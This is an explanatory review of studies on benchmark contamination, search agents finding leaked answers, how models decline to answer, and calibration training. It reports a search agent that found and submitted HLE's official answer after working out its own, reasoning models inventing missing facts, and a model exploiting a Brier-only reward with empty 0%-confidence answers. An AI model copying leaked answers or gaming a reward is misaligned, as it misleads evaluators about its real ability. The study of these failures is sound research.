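If a model has memorised a question's exact wording, it should do worse on a reworded version. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared results on original and reworded questions from four older benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. In the standard leak condition, those models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, after adjustment for changes in difficulty.

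Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.997). The largest suspicious gap was about 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems. These models are much older than today's leading models.

A stable ranking is less reassuring for calibration than for accuracy. If every model memorised the same 30% of an exam, their ranking might not change, but each would still look better calibrated than it was.

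Rewording questions to detect contamination can make them harder. Models with no deliberate leak lost about 21 points on reworded HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, so a researcher must compare each model with a clean one. Rewording also misses models that trained on the reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng could detect those models only by adding newly written questions.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six leading models on MMLU and found that most lost accuracy as the wording moved further from the original. It also asked models to fill in hidden parts of 513 questions and flagged an average of 72.5% as memorised. That figure probably overstates memorisation, because it includes partial matches and because a knowledgeable model can often guess a missing answer option. DeepSeek-R1 partly reproduced the hidden option in 76.6% of cases but never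 recalled a hidden word exactly.

Neither study included GPQA or HLE, whose technical wording would be difficult to change without altering the problem. Shuffling the answer options is easier, and it would detect a model that had memorised only the correct option's letter, but not one that had memorised its text. It also can't be used on the 76% of HLE questions that have no options.

Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight models and found no statistically significant differences. For GPT-5, the developer reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This suggests that the developers probably didn't inflate their scores when reporting them. But both sets of scores came from the same public questions, so contamination would have raised both.

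### Finding the answers during the test

A model with a search tool can find an official answer without having seen it in training. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a Scale AI study separate from the one on o3, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity. They flagged a question if an agent retrieved a page whose URL suggested it was a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site.

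Each agent retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of HLE questions. On GPQA, which the researchers ran four times, the share was between 1.9% and 4.2%. On one HLE question, an agent worked out an answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

On HLE, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leaks raised overall HLE accuracy by only about half a point. By the formula above, even perfect copying with full confidence on 3.4% of questions would narrow a 40-point confidence gap by less than 1.5 points.

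The leaks had little visible effect on overall GPQA accuracy, which stayed about the same whether the agents searched freely, searched without Hugging Face or didn't search at all. However, one agent did worse on its flagged questions when the site was blocked. The agents could already answer most of GPQA. If an agent would get a question right anyway, finding the official answer can't raise accuracy, but it may raise confidence, for example from 70% to 100%. It also removes any reason to abstain, so leaks may increase coverage.

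Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in the same study, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure therefore applies only to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. It is also incomplete, because the study checked only for certain words in the URLs of Hugging Face pages.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also examined the pages' contents. Their main test used Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on 149 medical questions from HLE. Search raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 24.8%, a gain of 14 right answers. The agent found the official answer on a page for only three of the questions and got all three right, so copied answers can explain at most three of the 14.

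The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, inflation of up to 4%. This matches the difference between the agent's overall accuracy and its 20.8% accuracy on questions for which it found no suspicious addresses. But the agent never found the official answer for 69 of the 72 questions with suspicious addresses, so copying can't explain most of the four-point difference.

Older medical exams leak far more than GPQA and HLE. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without. GPQA and HLE could become as exposed as MedQA if more websites copy them, and the effect might again be barely visible in accuracy.

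Both studies of search agents measured accuracy rather than confidence. Researchers could measure the effect on confidence directly by asking each agent how confident it is, as a percentage, before and after it opens a page with the official answer.

### What the defences miss

Dataset makers often include a marker string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove copies of a test from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on a copy. Han and colleagues found that people who reposted HLE and GPQA had sometimes cut the strings out. A marker also doesn't help with reworded questions, or when developers don't look for it.

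Hugging Face requires users to request access to the official copies of both exams, but anyone with access can repost the questions. Han and colleagues asked for several unofficial HLE copies to be taken down or restricted.

HLE's organisers also tried to remove questions that a search could answer. According to Scale Labs' page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it. People then checked each one and removed it if the answer was easy to find. The organisers used GPT-4o's search tools and Perplexity's Sonar models, so they couldn't catch questions that only a better search agent could answer. They also couldn't account for pages that appeared after they fixed the set in April 2025. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before HLE's release, accuracy was lower than with ordinary search, so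 later pages had probably helped, although the date filter was unreliable for pages with missing information.

Blocking websites during a test is now common. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists 39 results on the full exam up to July 2026 and marks 29 whose developers mention some filtering. Zoom warns that blocking Hugging Face alone isn't enough, since blogs and papers also discuss the questions. The organisers' paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, prints several as examples, including the one about the hummingbird's tendons. Giving every agent the same closed collection of documents is stricter, but it doesn't test how agents would search the open web.

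### HLE's private questions

A held-out set, which the organisers keep private, can reveal memorisation that other defences miss. The model in the first example would be overconfident by 28 points on the public questions and 40 on the private ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) demonstrates this principle with a medical benchmark that keeps 70% of its cases private. The researchers gave one system the public cases and their answers in its prompt, and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones.

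HLE has a private set of similar quality and difficulty, but Scale Labs say they don't currently report results on it. With 500 private questions, they could detect an accuracy difference of about five points between the public and private sets for a model that gets half of HLE right. Publishing the model's average confidence on both sets as well would show whether its calibration also depends on the questions being public.

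Such a comparison would also detect overfitting that happens without a leak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that repeated use of a benchmark favours methods that suit it. If a developer tries twenty ways of asking for confidence and keeps the one with the lowest error on HLE, its error will probably be higher on new questions.

Equal results on public and private questions wouldn't prove that a model was uncontaminated, because in the experiments on close variants, training also raised accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Comparing results with those on a different exam in the same subjects would help to detect this effect. Private questions also lose their value once they become public, as some did when the organisers moved them into HLE-Rolling. Testing a company's model on private questions usually means sending the company the questions, though not the answers.

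Researchers could measure the effect on confidence by deliberately leaking test questions to a small model. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) uses this design to measure accuracy on GSM8K, with 660 test questions leaked and 659 withheld. HLE would suit this design better than GPQA Diamond because it has more questions. If half of each exam were leaked and accuracy were near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the halves would be about 4 percentage points on HLE and 14 on Diamond.

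Wrong official answers can also help detect memorisation, without the need for private questions. A capable model that had never seen HLE's faulty question about the nerve palsy should answer "midbrain". A model that instead gives the original wrong answer with 100% confidence, and does the same on many other faulty questions, has probably memorised the official answers. The check is weaker on GPQA, where a model can pick a wrong official answer by elimination or by luck. It can also raise false alarms when the official answer repeats a common misconception.

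## What do models do when they may decline to answer?

Models that may decline to answer withhold wrong answers more often than right ones, but usually only slightly. On HLE, four models that could retract their answers kept more than half of the wrong ones. Models also respond poorly to stated penalties for wrong answers, and many answer questions that lack the facts needed to solve them.

A model may have reason to decline because it is unsure of the answer or because the question leaves out information needed to answer it. Suppose an exam says that 25 millilitres of 0.8-molar sodium hydroxide neutralise 2.0 grams of an acid with one acidic hydrogen per molecule, and asks for the acid's molar mass. The answer is 100 grams per mole, but a model that is unsure of its chemistry may do better to decline. If the exam asked only "What is the acid's molar mass?", knowing more chemistry wouldn't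 help, so even the best model should decline, preferably by pointing out what is missing. Most experiments test only one of these cases.

### Taking back an answer on HLE

In Kumaran's experiment, each model gave an answer and rated its confidence before learning that it could withhold the answer, so the option couldn't influence the answer or the rating. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each of the four reasoning models withheld its wrong answers than its right ones.

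| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.6 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.6 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| Kimi K2 Think | 4.7 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.2 | 25.9 | 19.5 | 7.9 |

A model that withheld every wrong answer and no right ones would have a gap of 100 points, and one that declined at random would have a gap of about zero. The sixteen gaps average 14 points. The smallest is Kimi K2 Think's on SimpleQA, where it withheld 17.2% of its wrong answers and 12.5% of its right ones. The largest is GPT-oss-120B's on MMLU-Pro, where it withheld 29.2% of its wrong answers and 3.3% of its right ones.

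Luck is unlikely to explain why all sixteen gaps are positive, even though the gaps aren't fully independent because the models shared questions. If the gaps were independent and the models had declined at random, all sixteen would be positive only about once in 65,000 tries. The individual gaps are less certain. For example, GPT-oss-120B got only about 20 HLE questions right, so its eight-point gap there has a margin of error of more than 20 points.

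On HLE, letting models decline to answer did little to improve the accuracy of the answers they did give. The last column shows this accuracy, calculated from the other three columns.

| Model | Accuracy before declining | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Accuracy of answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.8% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K2 Think | 19.5% | 13.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
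| Qwen 3 235B | 8.8% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 7.0% | 38.9% | 46.8% | 8.0% |

If each wrong answer lost one point, declining would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score per question from −0.36 to −0.23, which is still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question. Only about 13% of the answers it withheld were right, so its choice of which to withhold was reasonable, but it withheld only 18% of its answers when 68% were wrong.

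How often a model declines depends heavily on the prompt's wording, so an abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. Kumaran's standard prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. Kumaran tested four models that answered without extended reasoning, both with and without this warning. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o declined 72% of the questions with the warning and 35% without it. The warning did not make GPT-4o much better at choosing which questions to decline, since the gap between wrong and right answers was 19.5 points with the warning and 17.3 points without it.

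### Declining as a fifth option

An earlier experiment let models decline while they were choosing an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the researchers measured their confidence from token probabilities and by asking the models directly. In the second, a fifth option let the models decline. In the third, the researchers altered one model's internal activity to see whether this changed how often it declined, and in the fourth, they set an explicit confidence threshold for answering.

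The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it declined only 4% of the questions, so the results describe models that declined more often.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline by choosing the fifth option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Per hundred questions, the option to decline reduced right answers by about 34 and wrong answers by about 23. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

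Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for errors. With a one-point penalty, GPT-4o's average score would fall from +0.27 to +0.17 per question. With a three-point penalty, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, it would rise from −0.45 to −0.10, still worse than declining every question. The trade breaks even at a threshold of about 60%.

GPT-4o could have used its confidence much better when choosing which questions to answer. It declined half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%, but it shifted from declining to answering only gradually, and the fitted curve implies that it would still decline about a quarter of the time at 97%. The ideal rule is to answer only above a fixed confidence threshold. If GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but always picked those with the highest token probabilities, roughly 80% of its answers would have been right.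 This estimate assumes bell-shaped distributions of confidence and uses the AUROC of 0.74 that Kumaran later measured for GPT-4o on questions of the same kind. The earlier paper gives an AUROC of 0.90, which would make the possible improvement even larger.

The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o may therefore have declined some questions because it suspected that no option was correct and others because it didn't know the answer, and the results don't show which reason applied in each case.

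### Does confidence cause a model to decline?

Confidence could predict declining without causing it. For example, a model might have learned to decline questions on certain topics and also happen to be less confident about them. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the effect of confidence on declining with the effects of each question's difficulty, how well retrieved text matched it, and its subject and wording. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

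The researchers then used activation steering to intervene in Gemma 3. They recorded the model's internal activity on 50 questions it had answered correctly, including 25 where it strongly preferred answering to declining and 25 where the preference was slight. The difference between the two groups' average activity was a pattern associated with confidence, which the researchers could add to or subtract from the model's activity on new questions.

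Without steering, Gemma 3 declined 28.2% of the 500 test questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the high-confidence steering. With a one-point penalty for errors, the average scores would be nearly the same, at about 0.06 and 0.07 respectively.

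A weakness of this test is that adding the pattern may have directly changed the model's tendency to decline, because the researchers built the pattern by contrasting the model's preference for answering with its preference for declining. Kumaran's later test on Gemma 4 largely avoids this problem because it used activity recorded just after the model answered, before any mention of declining, and compared answers with high and low stated confidence. Kumaran also removed the part of the pattern that overlapped with token probabilities.

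On 200 separate questions, pushing Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it decline more often. Pushing it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely declined to begin with. This is good evidence that, in this one model, the internal state behind stated confidence also influences whether it declines.

Most of that state seems to form after the model has chosen an answer. A classifier that read Gemma 4's activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.94 just after the answer.

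### Why stated confidence is a poor second check

Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will decline to answer than of whether its answer is right. On HLE, this holds for three of the four models. For Qwen 3 235B, stated confidence predicted declining with an AUROC of 0.79 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.62. For GPT-oss-120B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.59. Kimi K2 Think was the exception, at 0.54 and 0.62.

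Stated confidence may add less protection than expected when a model can already decline to answer. Suppose declining stops 30% of a model's wrong answers, and hiding every answer below some stated confidence would also stop 30% by itself. Together, the two checks would stop 51% if they were independent, but only 30% if they caught the same answers. Kumaran's results suggest a substantial overlap, because wrong answers that a model gives instead of declining also tend to get high stated confidence. A check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment of its own answer, such as a search or a second model, might catch more of the remaining errors.

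### Can models follow a stated threshold?

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for help. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

GPT-4o asked for help more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or ask for help was approximately

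1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both figures in percentage points. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o therefore reached this point at a threshold of about 46% instead of the ideal 80%. At 60% confidence, it reached it at about 10%. The ideal rule would replace 1.80 with 1 and 97.6 with zero. GPT-4o's caution was partly reasonable, though, because help from an all-knowing model is worth more than the zero points an exam gives for "I don't know".

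For the other models, the multiplier on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 needed a different prompt because, with the original, it asked for help on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the original and chose one that made Gemma 3 ask for help every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma 3 can thus respond to thresholds with suitable wording, but its result doesn't show how it would behave with an ordinary instruction.

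### Points for right answers, errors and declining

When a prompt states the points for right and wrong answers instead of a confidence threshold, the model has to work out for itself when to decline. The earlier study of GPQA and HLE found that models did not decline more often as penalties for wrong answers rose, and an experiment on short factual questions found much the same in a newer model.

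*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) stated in the prompt how many points each outcome was worth, but did not train the models on those points. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Whenever a model declined, the researchers then required its best guess, to see whether the withheld answer would have been right. The table shows GPT-5 mini's responses alongside the confidence threshold that each set of points implies.

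| Points for right / wrong / declining | Ideal threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger had almost no effect. GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was nearly certain, but 42.5% of its answers were wrong, so it would have lost an average of about 42 points per answer. The reward for declining had more effect. Still, when declining earned 40 points and answering earned at most one, the model should have declined every question, and it fell well short of that.

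Zong and colleagues' full method, I-CALM, combines a points scheme, which gives 0.4 points for declining, with a request for a confidence percentage and a short list of principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, a gap of 44 points. The gap was 38 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 49 for Llama 3 8B, an older and much smaller model. These gaps are larger than any in Kumaran's experiment, but PopQA asks for short written answers to factual questions, and recognizing a missing fact may be easier than finding an error in a long solution.

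Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method that withheld the same number of answers, choosing those with the lowest stated confidence. They report that I-CALM improved the gap by 28.7% on average. Most of that improvement came from Llama 3 8B, where the gap rose from 28 to 49 points. For GPT-5 mini, the simpler method did better, with a gap of 48 points.

I-CALM looks less impressive under its own scoring. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, for an average of 0.34 points per question. The other two models scored 0.37 and 0.21. All three would have scored 0.40 by declining every question. When the prompt only asked GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and would have scored 0.45 under the same scoring. The researchers regard that as too much declining. A company whose customers want answers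 might agree, but then 0.4 points is too high a reward for declining.

When GPT-5 mini was not asked for a confidence percentage, it answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and the gap between wrong and right answers fell from 44 to 30 points. Asking a model for its confidence can therefore change how often it declines to answer.

### Questions with the context removed

All the questions in these experiments had answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that no model could properly answer. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 such questions, including questions with false premises, unsolved problems and requests that leave out essential details. One dataset, GPQA-Abstain, comes from GPQA Diamond.

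To make GPQA-Abstain, the researchers used a text-matching rule to find questions that begin with some context, such as the conditions of an experiment, before asking for an answer. They paired each one with a copy that leaves out the context. Diamond has 198 questions, so there can be at most 198 pairs. A model should answer the original and decline the copy. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. Saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty and pointing out what is missing all count as declining.

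A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response counted as declining. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, measured recall would be

12% + 0.76 × true recall

A true recall of 80% would appear as about 73%, and a 20-point difference between two models would shrink to about 15 points. But the judge's errors can't be this even on every dataset, because some models had a measured recall near zero on a set of medical questions that omitted the patient's details.

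GPQA-Abstain has two other possible sources of error. A text-matching rule can't determine whether the deleted context was essential, so some of the shortened questions may still be answerable. A model that had memorised GPQA might also give the original answer to a shortened question. The test would count this as a failure to decline, and the model would have failed to mention the missing context, but it wouldn't have invented anything.

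### Reasoning models declined less

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Recall was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. It fell even on the mathematics and science sets, which include GPQA-Abstain, although reasoning training concentrates on those subjects.

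The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then solved the completed problem. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so they sometimes raised a doubt and then gave a definite answer anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate on complete questions, but didn't improve its abstention recall on one set of mathematics problems and lowered it on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

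Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards are the cause, because they favour definite answers. Results from Tülu 3, an open model with a version released after each training stage, give this some support. Its recall fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check. But on questions with missing context, recall fell most sharply much earlier, when the model was learning from example responses. The researchers think those examples may have included too few incomplete questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 had similar average recall with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

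The researchers raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models with a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) that described when not to give a definite answer. The prompt caused few extra refusals of answerable questions, but the researchers doubt that a prompt can correct the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure may not apply to current ones. The best later evidence on faulty exam questions is Alibaba's audit of HLE, in which newer models were only slightly less confident when a question's wording was faulty. The prompt didn't invite those models to object, so the audit can't show how often they would have declined.

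### Why one skill doesn't guarantee the other

Declining a hard question well requires a model to judge whether its own answer is likely to be right. A model could be good at this and still fail to decline an incomplete question, because it assumes that every question has a solution and doesn't notice that this one doesn't determine an answer. In the acid example, it might fill in a common acid, calculate that acid's molar mass correctly and state 95% confidence, which would be justified for the calculation but not for the choice of acid.

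A model could learn to object whenever a calculation question contains no numbers. It would do well on many questions with missing context, but the habit wouldn't help it notice an error in its solution to an HLE question that includes all the necessary information.

A model that knew every answer in GPQA Diamond would never need to decline the original questions, but it should still decline every copy that lacks essential context. As models approach full marks, training on complete questions gives them fewer reasons to decline. Assuming that an answer exists works well on such questions, so a model can become more accurate while checking that assumption less often. In AbstentionBench, models with higher accuracy were better at declining incomplete school mathematics problems, but worse at declining questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

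Current models' success on short factual questions is limited evidence that they can handle questions with missing information. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, makes few errors on AA-Omniscience because it declines many of the questions it can't answer. But every question in that test has an answer, so the result doesn't show whether Carbon would detect that a chemist's question left out the solvent.

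A warning meant for questions without a correct option can do harm when every question has one. Kumaran's cautious prompt warned GPT-4o about such questions on SimpleQA, although every question had a correct option. GPT-4o withheld 65% of its right answers with the warning and 28% without it. The prompt also said that it was better to be safe than sorry, so the warning may not have caused the whole increase.

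GPQA-Abstain could measure both skills if researchers scored them separately. At present, a model that declines an original question because it doesn't know the answer lowers its precision, the share of its refusals that the test counts as justified, even though declining may have been sensible. Researchers could ask for a best guess after each such refusal, as Zong and colleagues did on PopQA. If the guesses are usually wrong, the model is declining for lack of knowledge and is right to do so. For the shortened copies, researchers could require the model to name the missing information, so that a model that replies "I don't know" to both versions gets no credit for noticing the gap.

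## Does longer reasoning or training for calibration help on hard questions?

Longer reasoning and calibration training both help on hard questions, but less than calibration scores suggest. Longer reasoning makes models more accurate on GPQA, but also more confident in the answers they still get wrong. Training that rewards well-calibrated confidence cuts calibration error sharply, but on GPQA most of the gain comes from lower average confidence. Asking a model several times and combining its stated confidence with the agreement between its answers better separates right answers from wrong ones.

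### More reasoning on GPQA

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, high effort raised the models' average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points compared with low effort, and lowered their expected calibration error by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about five points, because otherwise the error would have fallen by the full 10.8. Calibration improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

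The pattern was the opposite on SimpleQA's short factual questions, where accuracy barely rose with more reasoning and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence. Average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort.

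*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as a model reasoned. Models without reasoning training also improved when their prompt included three examples of slow, careful thinking. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the problems got harder, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as they found a smaller share of the solutions.

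By contrast, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate change. Its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 points as its reasoning budget rose from zero to 384 tokens. On a similar set about causes of cancer, it grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points.

One explanation is that reasoning improves calibration when a model can use it to find or check the answer. A model can recheck a derivation, but it can't work out by reasoning an expert panel's verdict that it never learned. This would fit the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA, although the slow-thinking examples came from TriviaQA, a factual set, and still improved calibration. HLE-Diamond, which separates reasoning questions from knowledge questions, would be a good test of this explanation.

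### How reasoning adds unwarranted certainty

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) suggest in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that a model can commit to an early guess. Its first few sentences favour one answer, and because it bases each new sentence on the earlier ones, the rest of its reasoning tends to support that answer, whether or not it is right.

Accuracy can still rise while this happens. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right after brief reasoning and states 70% confidence. Longer reasoning corrects ten of its errors but raises its confidence to 90% on every answer. Its accuracy is now 70%, but its overconfidence has doubled from 10 percentage points to 20.

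Hiremath and Hiremath offer weak evidence for this mechanism. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning budget. But they also report a calibration error of only 1.5% at the largest budget, which is impossible with so large a gap. Mei and colleagues' finding that confidence rose on persistent errors is better evidence.

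Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the original reasoning and asked it to find flaws. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

### More reasoning when a model may decline

*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether extra reasoning helps a system decide which answers to release. The researchers gave two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, 30 hard competition mathematics problems, with reasoning budgets of 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model began to stop early, they added "Wait" to keep it reasoning. The system released an answer only if the answer's token probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

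With no threshold, accuracy rose with the budget. At a threshold of 0.95, small budgets produced few answers, nearly all of them correct. Larger budgets produced more answers, but selective accuracy sometimes fell. A larger budget can still score higher if the penalty for errors is small. If a system goes from five correct answers and no errors to 17 correct answers and three errors, its selective accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. With a one-point penalty per error, its score rises from 5 to 14. With a 20-point penalty, the largest that Jurayj and colleagues considered, its score falls from 5 to −43.

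Extra reasoning also raised R1's average confidence in its right answers. R1 and s1 scored about equally when errors carried no penalty, but R1 did much better at large reasoning budgets with a one-point penalty and the 0.95 threshold, a difference that an accuracy leaderboard would not show. The test is small, though, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. It also used only answerable questions, whereas AbstentionBench found that reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable ones.

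### A reward for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, whatever its stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p, the average value of y, gives the expected reward:

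p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, p. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the model's expected reward under this scheme and two alternatives. Log loss is another standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, but it has no upper limit.

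| Response | Correctness and Brier term | Brier term alone | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 60% confidence | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Best answer, 95% confidence | 0.24 | −0.36 | −0.63 |
| Best answer, 20% confidence | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the combined reward, a model scores highest by giving its best answer and honestly reporting its confidence. Under the Brier term alone or log loss, it can score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

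*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. Doubling the Brier term brings it back, because a deliberately wrong answer then earns a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. In the paper's experiments, models trained on text and mathematics questions exploited some unsafe rewards on selected questions, while the safe rewards resisted exploitation.

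Safe rewards can still differ in how confident they make models. Some penalise overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and Tan and colleagues found that models trained on these tended to be less confident than models trained on other safe rewards. The Brier term penalises both errors equally.

They also connect these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams. A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers at every threshold below 70% and declines at every higher one. Averaging its exam scores over many thresholds gives a safe reward. Damani and colleagues' formula corresponds to an average that weights low thresholds more heavily. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a more cautious reward, which may suit developers whose users can tolerate few errors.

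### What carried over to GPQA?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several supplied paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't reliably answer some questions. On the standard version of HotpotQA, the combined reward gave a calibration error of 3%, compared with 37% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

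They then tested the model on GPQA without further training, and did the same with versions trained on mathematics. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have received if its confidence in every answer had equaled its overall accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 51% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
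| HotpotQA, correctness only | 39.5% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 41.5% | 16% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 50.0% | 53% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, combined reward | 43.3% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, examples then combined reward | 32.6% | 8% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The combined reward greatly reduced overconfidence on GPQA but did little to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.55, with a margin of error of 0.05, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Every model would have had a better Brier score if it had given the same confidence for every answer, with improvements ranging from slight to large.

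The mathematics-trained model was also 6.7 points less accurate than its counterpart trained only for correctness, although that difference is about the margin of error. The version that first learned from worked examples of doubt lost 17 points, partly because it often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised its average accuracy on the non-mathematics sets from 43.8% to 49.8%.

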